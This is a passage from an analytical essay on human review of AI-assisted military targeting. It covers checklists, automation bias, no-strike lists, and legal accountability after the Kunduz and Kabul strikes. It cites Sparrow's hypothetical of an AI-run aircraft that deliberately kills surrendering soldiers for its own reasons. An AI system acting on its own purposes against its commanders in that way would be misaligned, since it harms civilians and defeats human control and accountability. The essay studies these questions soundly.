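*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) takes the opposing view. It argues that bad data probably led to the strike and that the deeper fault was a poor process for choosing targets. American forces had made similar mistakes before. In 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and in 2021 another US strike killed ten civilians. In both cases, Crootof writes, operators read ambiguous information as proof of what they already believed. A study of more than 2,000 incidents attributed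 half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan to misidentification.

From 2022, the Pentagon tried to reduce such errors with a new policy, about 166 staff, and a plan that included using AI. Under Hegseth, it eliminated those staff posts. No one can say whether the staff would have noticed the wall in Minab, but checking for such things was close to the purpose of their work.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, also emphasizes checking. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error happen faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, so an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers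 don't supply them.

On the public evidence, old data and weak checking explain more of the Minab strike than speed does. A missile strike on a fixed site on the first day of a war was probably planned in advance. If the file was the problem, analysts had at least nine years to correct it, and a lack of time on 28 February can't explain why they didn't.

Speed may still have made such a strike more likely by increasing the number of targets. Suppose that one file in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building and that nobody catches the error. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit such a building about once every five days, while one that strikes 1,000 will hit two a day. The error rate is invented, but CSIS attributes the tenfold increase to Maven. If the United States had been able to strike only 100 targets on the first day, it might not have hit the building in Minab.

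The reported warnings complicate both explanations. If someone did warn that the building was a school and others ignored the warning, a person had already caught the mistake, and ten more minutes of review would have helped only if the warning had reached someone able and willing to stop the strike.

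## Do checklists protect judgement or replace it?

A checklist is one way to get a warning to someone who can act on it. It could require the officer in charge to ask aloud, before each strike, whether anyone in the room knows a reason to stop. Surgical teams do something similar, and researchers have measured the results. But many military checklists are mainly forms, and some software now completes the items, so a finished checklist can mean that someone asked the question aloud, that someone filled in a form, or that software did.

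### A reminder, a record or an automatic tick

Take an item that could expose an outdated file like the one suspected in Minab: "Compare the target with a recent image."

The item can remind people to do something they might have forgotten. For example, an officer reads it out, an analyst compares last week's satellite picture with the one in the file, and they see that a wall now separates the building from the base.

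When a checklist item is used as a record, the analyst ticks "recent image reviewed" and signs the form. Investigators can use the form later, and an analyst who expects an investigation may take more care. But because the review takes several minutes and ticking the box takes a second, a tired analyst may tick it without reviewing the image.

Checklist automation is software that divides the review of a target into set items, then prompts a person to complete them, fills them in or ticks them off. If an item requires a recent image, a program could search the archive, find one from the past 30 days and turn the item green. The green mark would correctly show that a recent image exists, even if nobody has looked at it. An officer who sees a row of green marks may not know which items a person checked.

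A reminder can easily turn into a record when headquarters asks for proof that staff are using it. The added paperwork then gives staff a reason to want software that does it for them.

### Checks that armies already use

American staff follow detailed standards when they propose a target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page manual that sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. To validate a target, staff must connect its function to the commander's objectives and show that it meets the requirements of the law of war. For example, a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network would be a target, while the network itself is the adversary.

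The standard makes analysts state what a target does for the enemy, so they have to write "brigade headquarters" rather than just "office building". But it can't ensure that the description stays true, and "brigade headquarters" may still be in the file after the brigade has left.

Staff also check targets against a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how Palantir's software automates this. The program always searches the global no-strike list, along with any other data the customer selects, for civilian buildings within a set distance of the proposed target. The customer chooses that distance and how many times staff must run the search.

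A program that checks targets against a no-strike list won't skip the check at four in the morning, when a person might forget it. But an empty result means only that the selected data contained no protected building within the selected distance. The list can be out of date, so Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations, recent photographs and aid workers' reports. AI can search these for signs of civilians, and users then confirm or reject the results. The search will still miss a clinic that opened last week if nobody has reported it.

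The collateral damage estimate comes next. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's method, in a version from 2009 that has become public, has five levels:

1. Staff confirm what the target is and look for civilian or protected objects nearby.
2. They compare the distance to those objects with general figures for the type of weapon.
3. They choose a particular weapon and repeat the comparison with its own figures.
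4. They look for ways to reduce the danger, such as a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack.
5. If civilians are still within range, they estimate how many the attack would kill or injure.

The staff can stop at the level where no civilian object remains within the weapon's hazard distance. This is a good use of a procedure because it makes them consider a smaller or better-aimed weapon before they estimate casualties. The result still depends on the target's identity, which staff settle at the first level. The method also doesn't account for people passing by, such as a family walking into the orchard.

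These checks take time. David Deptula, a retired general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target in Syria. He thinks such tools are useful but would not suit a war with China, which could involve tens of thousands of targets a day.

### What happened in operating theatres

Surgery provides the best evidence that a short list can save lives. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduced themselves by name and role, and said what they thought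 might go wrong.

The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The researchers did not assign patients or hospitals at random, so something other than the checklist may have caused part of the improvement.

In one of the poorer hospitals, it is fairly clear how the checklist could have helped. Staff gave preventive antibiotics properly to 30 per cent of the patients who needed them before it was introduced and to 96 per cent afterwards, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. In one of the richer hospitals, complications fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent, which is harder to explain because staff carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after. Perhaps the conversations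 helped, or perhaps people worked more carefully because they were part of a study.

A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Nearly all soon reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals.

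| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How the list arrived | A local leader, training and visits from researchers | Public reporting, with no required team training |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. That range includes a modest benefit but not a halving of deaths.

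Part of the difference comes from the patients. About 61 per cent of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures and a fifth were on eyes, and such patients rarely die with or without a checklist. This can't be the whole explanation, because deaths also fell by only about 8 per cent among patients who stayed in hospital. The hospitals' previous habits matter too. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths was statistically significant in the poorer countries but not in the richer ones, where the death rate went from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent.

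*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate between researchers from both studies. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who defended the checklist, blamed poor implementation in Ontario. They cited Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a well-supported safety programme. They also cited South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22 per cent in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training, with no such change in the state's other hospitals. David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that hospitals able to complete such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. The only randomised study by then, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths.

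Haynes and Gawande also objected that the Ontario study measured results too soon. This objection is weak because their own study began collecting results in the first week of use. Their point about training is better, although 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported some kind of special programme when they introduced the checklist. Both sides agreed that checklists can improve teamwork, and the sceptics wanted hospitals to keep using them.

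The evidence on antibiotics is probably the most useful part for targeting. The checklist worked where it prompted people to take an effective step they had often skipped. Prompting staff to get a new image of the target, or to phone someone who knows the town, could have a similar effect. An item that only has staff confirm what is already in the file can't help in this way.

### When the record looks better than the work

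Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance figures. Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety expert, doubted those figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Such figures can be far from what people do. A later paper, *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records, in which a nurse ticked off the items. The records showed 89 per cent of the items as complete, but on the video staff had completed 47 per cent.

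The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. A doctor who silently checked for an allergy would have been recorded as missing that item. But the checklist is meant to be spoken so that the whole team hears it. The records also look suspiciously uniform, since staff had ticked the same 12 opening items in 31 of the 45. The pause before the first cut had eight items and typically lasted about 42 seconds.

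These teams had the patient in front of them and agreed to the filming. A targeting staff makes decisions about people it can't see and learns about its mistakes late or never, so its forms are probably no more accurate than the hospital's.

Defenders of American practice often cite the number of checks. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) rejects the claim that people approved strikes in Iran within seconds and without meaningful review. It argues that analysts, lawyers and commanders still check each proposal against rigid criteria. Marijan worries in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster targeting makes judgement "procedural rather than reflective". Both could be right, because a staff can apply rigid criteria to every target without reflecting on any of them.

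### A number in place of a judgement

Some checklist items do more damage when staff complete them faithfully. Dorsey argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that armies increasingly turn the legal judgement about civilian harm into arithmetic. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a fixed limit on expected civilian casualties like those Israeli officers described in Gaza. Checking an estimate against a limit is much easier than weighing the harm.

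A single wrong entry can change a checklist's result, as this invented example shows. A weapon would damage ten flats, the software uses a standard figure of three people per flat, and the staff expect the blast to kill one occupant in ten. The estimate is 10 × 3 × 0.1 = 3 deaths, which is below the cut-off of five, so the box turns green. But families from the next district have moved in with relatives, and each flat now holds eight people. The estimate should be 10 × 8 × 0.1 = 8. An officer who sees only "3, below limit" has no reason to ask whether more people have moved in, and even a correct estimate would not show whether the target justified the expected deaths.

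Dorsey acknowledges that this habit is older than AI and that decision-support software can sometimes help protect civilians. The concern is that software spreads the habit by producing such numbers quickly and for many more targets. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) adds that relying too much on computed results could make civilian harm seem normal.

A limit on expected deaths does not change with a commander's mood, so it can stop an angry commander from accepting 50. It works best as a point at which a strike must go to someone more senior. It is dangerous when staff treat every strike below it as approved.

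In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) apply a legal test to such software and reject the common view that it needs little regulation because it merely aids people. They are concerned that speed, system errors and human biases could together lead an army to break its duty to take precautions.

Completing a checklist does not by itself fulfil that duty. A checklist helps when it leads someone to take a feasible step they would have skipped, but it undermines the duty if staff stop looking once every box is ticked, even though they could have flown another drone. Dorsey and Bo identify a legal risk but don't measure how often it leads to an unlawful strike, so their analysis is a reason to design checklists carefully, not to abandon them.

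A strike can pass the formal checks and still require judgement. In 2010 the American pilot Houston Cantwell was leading two F-16s above an Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the law and the rules of engagement allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings. But no vehicles were exploding, nobody in the convoy seemed to be dying, and bombs would also have destroyed nearby houses. The pilots held back, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived and destroyed the firing positions.

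The method for estimating collateral damage includes the question of whether a different weapon would do, but Cantwell still had to notice that the enemy's fire was having little effect and that the convoy could wait.

### Distance and practice

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, used the term "moral buffer" in the 2000s to describe how a screen can put emotional distance between an operator and the people a weapon will kill, and can let the operator feel that the computer is responsible. A checklist may add to this effect. An officer who has turned 12 boxes green has completed a task, and may feel that the decision came from the procedure.

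The strength of the effect in targeting is uncertain. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were more reluctant to strike on advice from software than on advice from human officers. If the software had been an effective moral buffer, they would more likely have been less reluctant to follow it. But they were answering a survey, and a buffer may build up over months of approvals.

*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, warns that reliance on AI can erode cognitive skills, which people may find too difficult to regain when they need them. An analyst who always starts from a completed form gets little practice in deciding what to look for. Regular exercises with a blank page and the raw images would preserve some of that skill and show commanders how much their staff still had.

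### Ninety seconds in an Australian command post

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army site, offers draft procedures for a commander with very little time. It opens with a scene set at 2:47 am, in which an ally's AI model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the Australian commander has never met, have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

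The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, improvises a question for the ally's staff, and approves the strike. It goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months. The article argues that Australia has published no standard for this situation, so each commander has to invent one on the spot.

It suggests five procedures for units to develop:

- **Confidence call-and-response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and a warning about where its data came from. The commander acknowledges each.
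- **Bias flag.** Staff mark a target if the model's training data is of unknown origin, if an ally supplied it, or if someone has recently updated the model.
- **Second pair of eyes.** Another officer must also approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five questions, and the commander acknowledges them.
- **After-action record.** The unit records the model, the score, the checks and any warning about the data, and higher headquarters reviews the records.

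The value of a checklist item depends largely on whether staff need evidence from outside the software to complete it. If they don't, the item won't expose a wrong label.

| Item | Can staff complete it without independent evidence? |
|---|---|
| Confidence call-and-response | Yes, by reading the screen |
| Bias flag | Yes; it needs facts about the model, not the target |
| Second pair of eyes | Yes, if both officers see the same file |
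| Legal question 1: is the target lawful on verification independent of the AI? | No, if they answer honestly |
| Legal question 2: does the proportionality assessment hold against the damage estimate? | Yes, if they accept the estimate |
| Legal question 3: where does the data come from, and which warnings apply? | Yes, by reading the labels |
| Legal question 4: do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike? | Yes, if they accept the description of the target |
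| Legal question 5: what would you ask if you had ten more seconds? | Yes, but they can't answer it by reading the screen |
| After-action record | Yes; the listed contents don't include what the strike hit |

Only the first legal question asks directly for evidence that could prove the software wrong. It would be much stronger if an honest "no" ended the attack. The bias flag explicitly doesn't stop a strike, and the article leaves the details of the script to units. The last question is also good because it may bring out a doubt that wasn't on the list. But if the commander says, "I would ask who lives upstairs", the staff need permission to take the time to find out.

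A different problem with the call-and-response is that reading "point nine four" aloud makes the number sound important without telling anyone more about this target. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), about software that processes invoices, explains that a model can give generally accurate confidence scores without being reliable in each case. There were seven targets on the list that night. If each had a true 94 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent, and the score would not show which target was wrong.

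The script also leaves little or no time for answers. Its five questions contain 76 words, which take about 30 seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace, and that is all the time the legal officer has. Units could shorten the wording, as the article invites them to, but they can't shorten the search for evidence in the same way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that people under time pressure find it difficult to verify such systems' recommendations independently. In a 90-second window, the script can therefore only establish whether someone verified the target earlier.

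The article recognises part of this danger, warning that if an army asks only whether operators followed the procedure, they will follow it correctly but think poorly. It also recommends that the Australian Defence Force publish a standard for every combination of targeting phase, time available and role of the AI. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, that would be 45 standards. This is a lot of doctrine, but it would let an army require a full check for a building it has watched for weeks and a shorter one for a launcher about to fire.

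### Slowing reviewers down

The Australian draft has the operator announce the confidence score before the commander gives a judgement, whereas Talbert would hide the score until the analyst had recorded a judgement. An army could combine the two by having everyone record a judgement before the score is read out.

Talbert's version still shows the recommendation at the start. An analyst who sees "launcher" in a box around the lorry already has an answer in mind, even without the 98 per cent. Kahn and colleagues' West Point experiment used a stricter order: cadets identified the aircraft before receiving any advice. A targeting staff could do the same by first showing analysts the video without the label. This would take longer, so it might be practical only for a random sample or for targets near civilians.

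Talbert's separation of the people who find targets from those who approve them is already largely American practice. In a unit too small for this, a short break or a second verification could partly replace it. A second person who sees the same evidence may repeat the first one's mistake, so the approver should be able to open the original images and reports easily.

Talbert requires the approver to explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If the approver can't do so plainly, the authorisation pauses. Talbert does not require the sentence in writing. Writing it down would help investigators, but it would tempt staff to paste in the sentence they used last time, and software could easily write it for them.

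One way to judge such a sentence is to ask whether it would fit another target equally well. "This is a validated enemy headquarters" would still fit the building after the clinic had replaced the brigade. "At 6:40 this morning the drone saw officers unloading radios at the door" would not, and a colleague could check it. Talbert accepts that such rules can become rituals if commanders treat them as compliance. Talbert bases the proposals on reasoning and research about anchoring (the pull of the first number a person sees) and reports no trial of them in a targeting cell.

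### Planted mistakes

Airports test more directly whether reviewers are paying attention. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. A targeting staff could similarly place false nominations in the queue, such as a school labelled as a barracks, with a photograph of the playground on the fourth page of the file.

The photograph is essential. If nothing in the file could reveal the mistake, the reviewer's approval shows only that the file is inadequate. An army might want to know that too, but it shouldn't blame the reviewer.

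Planted mistakes would also make errors less rare, and people miss rare things more often. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 real nominations are wrong. If the staff add 40 false ones, the reviewer will meet 50 mistakes in 1,040 files, or nearly 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. At ten minutes a file, the 40 extra files would take 6 hours and 40 minutes to review.

A small test gives only a rough result. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted mistakes, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. With 70 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. Commanders would therefore learn more from a whole team's results over several weeks than from one officer's results on a single afternoon.

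Planting fake targets to test reviewers is much more dangerous than running the same kind of test at an airport, because a missed fake could become a real attack. Software would have to block every planted target from reaching a firing unit, and someone would have to test that block. A copy of the queue with no connection to any weapon would be safer, though reviewers might behave differently if they knew they were using one. They might also learn to spot the style of the fakes, or reject more real targets to protect their scores. Staff can plant only the mistakes they have thought of. There seems to be no public account of an army testing reviewers of live nominations in this way.

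### Signs of a real review

Changing the evidence to see whether reviewers' decisions change is a better test of how careful they are than their refusal rate. Reviewers who refuse often could be refusing the wrong targets, and a low rate may mean that the software is good. In such a test, one group of officers could receive a file on the former headquarters, and another group the same file with a photograph of patients queuing outside. If both groups approve the strike equally often, the officers who received the photograph either didn't look at it or didn't think it mattered.

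An army could also borrow the Copenhagen method by recording a sample of reviews and comparing them with the completed forms. The recordings would show whether the analyst opened the image before ticking "image reviewed". Identical ticks across many files would be a reason to look more closely.

If an analyst says that a building looks like a school, commanders should be able to find out who received the warning, how long the strike waited and who decided to continue. They should also look at what happened to the analyst, because colleagues will notice if people who delay strikes stop getting promoted.

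None of this shows whether the decisions were correct. To find that out, somebody has to investigate a random sample of targets afterwards, using evidence the reviewers didn't have. The sample should include targets the reviewers refused, because otherwise the army will hear about refusals that let launchers escape but not about those that correctly spared farmers' lorries.

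## Who answers for a strike that a machine proposed and a person approved?

Suppose such an investigation finds that the shells hit the farmer's lorry and killed him and two children. The program had given the lorry's load of irrigation pipe a score of 98 per cent for "launcher". A colonel had told the staff to review 120 targets an hour, which allows 30 seconds for each. A captain ticked all 12 items on a checklist and approved the strike in 30 seconds.

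People who want someone to be accountable for these deaths may mean any of five things.

| Kind of accountability | What it requires | After the strike on the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Someone could have known better and acted differently | Probably shared by the captain, the colonel and whoever fielded the program |
| Criminal guilt | A crime, committed with the required state of mind | Unlikely, if the captain honestly believed the label |
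| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that a superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Unlikely, if the captain committed no crime |
| Military discipline | A breach of orders or duty, which can include carelessness | Difficult, because the captain completed every step |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the armed forces | Likely, if the army skipped a feasible check |

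A state may owe the family compensation even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of *Protocol I* to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove what the captain was thinking. But a mistaken strike isn't always a violation. If nobody could feasibly have found out what the lorry carried, the army's lawyers could argue that the strike broke no rule.

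### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) considers a case in which an armed drone mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle and its operator authorises the attack. Coco concludes that automation bias will often mean the operator is not guilty of a war crime.

The reason is the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. Under article 30 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". To prove the crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that the captain directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and that the captain intended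 this. The captain meant to hit the vehicle but believed it was a launcher, so the prosecutor would fail to prove intent.

Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. Article 32 allows it as a defence when it negates the mental element. Coco explains that the mistake must be honest but doesn't have to be reasonable, although a court may infer that a defendant didn't hold a very unreasonable belief. If the captain had studied a sharp close-up of pipes and sprinklers, the defence would be hard to believe. It would fail if the captain had mistaken the farmer for a different civilian, because the intended target would still have been a civilian.

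Suppose instead that the vehicle was a real launcher and the software had missed a family in the next house. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But the court's definition requires the accused to have judged the harm excessive, and Coco thinks an officer affected by automation bias will probably not have made that judgement. An officer who gives a strike less thought is therefore harder to convict of this crime.

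Some lawyers would close part of this gap by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. The captain would be wilfully blind if they thought the lorry was very probably civilian and kept the video closed so they could deny knowing. Coco reports that no case at the court has adopted this reading, and that the captain could still lack the intent to attack civilians.

### Would recklessness be enough?

Other courts have applied a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, and the ICRC's commentary on *Protocol I* takes the same view. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will.

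Recklessness depends on what the captain was thinking when approving the strike. Suppose a bulletin the week before had warned that the program sometimes mistook pipe for launch tubes. Approving the strike was reckless if the captain remembered the warning and thought the program might have made the same mistake, but not if the captain had never seen the bulletin and had no other reason for doubt. Automation bias often falls between these cases, as when the captain has read the bulletin but, after hundreds of correct labels, doesn't think of it. Coco argues that someone in that state is unaware of the risk, so even recklessness would not cover it unless the law counted risks that people take without noticing.

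Negligence would cover this case, because the test is what the captain should have noticed. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a crime of negligence for these systems, or even strict liability, which requires no mental element, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin has proposed a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime.

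Coco's practical argument is that people may check a machine more carefully if they have to answer for its mistakes. Some early experiments found this, but the evidence is disputed. The comparison to a reasonable person is also a problem, because if every officer in the headquarters has 30 seconds per target, a reasonable officer might well have approved the lorry too. A negligence law would then either acquit the captain or punish them for failing at a task that the colonel had made nearly impossible.

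The person who accepts a whole list may be easier to prosecute than the one who approves a single name. If Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, as Israeli officers reported, and its errors were independent, the chance that all 50 names on a list are right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. An officer who knew the error rate and ordered attacks on all 50 could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. That might be enough for a court that accepts recklessness in place of intent. At the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent to attack civilians, though its judges have treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of that intent.

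### When should the commander have known?

The colonel set the pace of the strikes but did not approve any of them. Article 87 of *Protocol I* requires commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. Article 86, which the ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) reproduces, makes superiors responsible if they knew of a breach, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes further by covering a military commander who "should have known" in the circumstances.

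If the bulletin about pipe had reached the colonel, the colonel would have had information about the fault. *Protocol I* requires a commander to have had information before being held responsible, but information that a program is faulty is not yet information that subordinates are breaking the law. If the colonel had never asked for error reports, a prosecutor would have a stronger case with the Rome Statute's wording, because under it a commander can be at fault for not finding out.

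The captain's innocence is an obstacle to both routes. Command responsibility under the Rome Statute concerns crimes by forces under the commander's control, and Coco doubts that it can apply if the operators lacked the mental element and so committed no crime. Under the usual view, the program can't count as the subordinate instead, because a subordinate must be a human being. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias would treat any forbidden act as a "crime" for this purpose, even if nobody is guilty of it, but Coco finds no support for this yet in practice or case law.

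*Protocol I* may leave more room for discipline. Article 86 refers to a "breach", not only a crime, and to "penal or disciplinary responsibility". If the captain failed to take a feasible precaution, that could be a breach without being a war crime, and a colonel who knew such failures were routine could arguably be disciplined for tolerating them.

Article 28 is unlikely to cover an official who bought the program, because it requires effective command or authority over the forces involved, and a procurement office normally has none over a captain in the field. The United States and Israel have ratified neither treaty, so in practice their own military justice systems decide most of these cases.

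### What followed Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how those systems work when people make the mistake themselves. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired for 30 minutes on a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking an insurgent-held building about 400 metres away. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off at short notice without it. According to *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* (Burns, 2016), someone emailed the data to the aircraft in flight, but the email never arrived and the sender didn't check.

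CENTCOM (2016), the US military command for the region, announced that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call this a war crime, because nobody had known that the building was a hospital, though the investigators concluded that the ground and air commanders should have known. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative punishments, including removal from command, written reprimands and retraining. Nobody faced a court martial.

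MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, objected that a grave breach does not require intent. She had a point, since recklessness can be enough on the tribunal's reading. But "should have known" describes negligence, and recklessness requires proof that someone recognised the risk and accepted it.

The United States paid $6,000 to each family of the dead and $3,000 to each injured person, and called the payments a gesture of sympathy. It also approved $5.7 million to rebuild the facility. But MSF wanted an independent investigation, and Zabihullah Neyazi, a nurse who had lost an arm and an eye, wanted a trial in Afghanistan with the victims' families present.

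On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, named Zemari Ahmadi and three of his children among the dead. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of law. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his explanation: "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

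Said called the strike an honest mistake and left discipline to the chain of command. Two senior generals reviewed his report, including the head of CENTCOM, the command responsible for operations in Afghanistan. Neither recommended punishment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*. The defence secretary approved changes to procedure, and *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) confirmed that no one would be disciplined.

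In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), the investigator, Said, describes an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. If ten people each make a small error, an investigator may find none serious enough to punish, even if the errors together killed a family. Software makes this problem worse by adding more contributors, including people who trained a model years earlier, but the United States had already failed to hold any individual accountable for the Kabul strike without it.

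### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a wrong has occurred and nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that advanced autonomous weapons would create one. In the paper's example, an aircraft run by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them. The argument runs as follows:

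1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer about the system's limits, and they can't predict or control the choices of a machine that learns.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chose the target, because the officer's orders didn't determine that choice.
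4. The machine is not responsible, because it could be responsible only if punishment made sense for it, which would require it to be able to suffer.
5. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible, using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but a weapon fails the requirement if typically nobody can be blamed for the deaths it causes.

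The third premise is easier to challenge. A commander who fires artillery is responsible for accepting the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Sparrow replies that a weapon that chooses targets is more than an inaccurate shell, and compares it to a child soldier, whom commanders don't fully control and who is too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison may count against his argument, because we blame adults for sending children into battle even if the adults didn't choose each victim. A commander can likewise be to blame for releasing a weapon whose choices nobody could predict.

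In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Other philosophers suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a blank cheque. The HALO Act's accountable commander would be a legal version of this. The family would know who was accountable, but whether it was fair to blame that commander would still depend on what the commander could know and change. The state also remains answerable and can pay compensation, though this may do little to change how officers behave.

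Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for some time, but warns that a version of it remains when a pilot relies on an AI to identify hostile aircraft. The captain is in much the same position. Even so, the program that labelled the lorry had no purposes of its own, and Sparrow treats existing weapons as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The colonel is to blame for the pace of the work, the testers are to blame if they never tried the program on lorries, and perhaps the captain is to blame too, but each did something much less serious than killing three people.

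### The nearest person takes the blame

When many people contribute to a failure, the public may still blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system, while the technology keeps its good reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off pumps that would have helped. They made mistakes, and newspaper headlines blamed human error, but the control room's design and the managers' neglect of known faults received less attention.

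In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her properly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system drove. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

The captain could easily become the next example, because the captain's name is on the approval. An army could truthfully announce that a human made the final decision without mentioning the 30 seconds. But Kunduz and Kabul ended differently. After Kunduz, the military punished people as senior as a general and withheld the names of those involved. After Kabul, it punished nobody. Elish is writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and notes that operators don't always take the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients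 massive overdoses in the 1980s, the operators couldn't see the fault, and the manufacturer was blamed.

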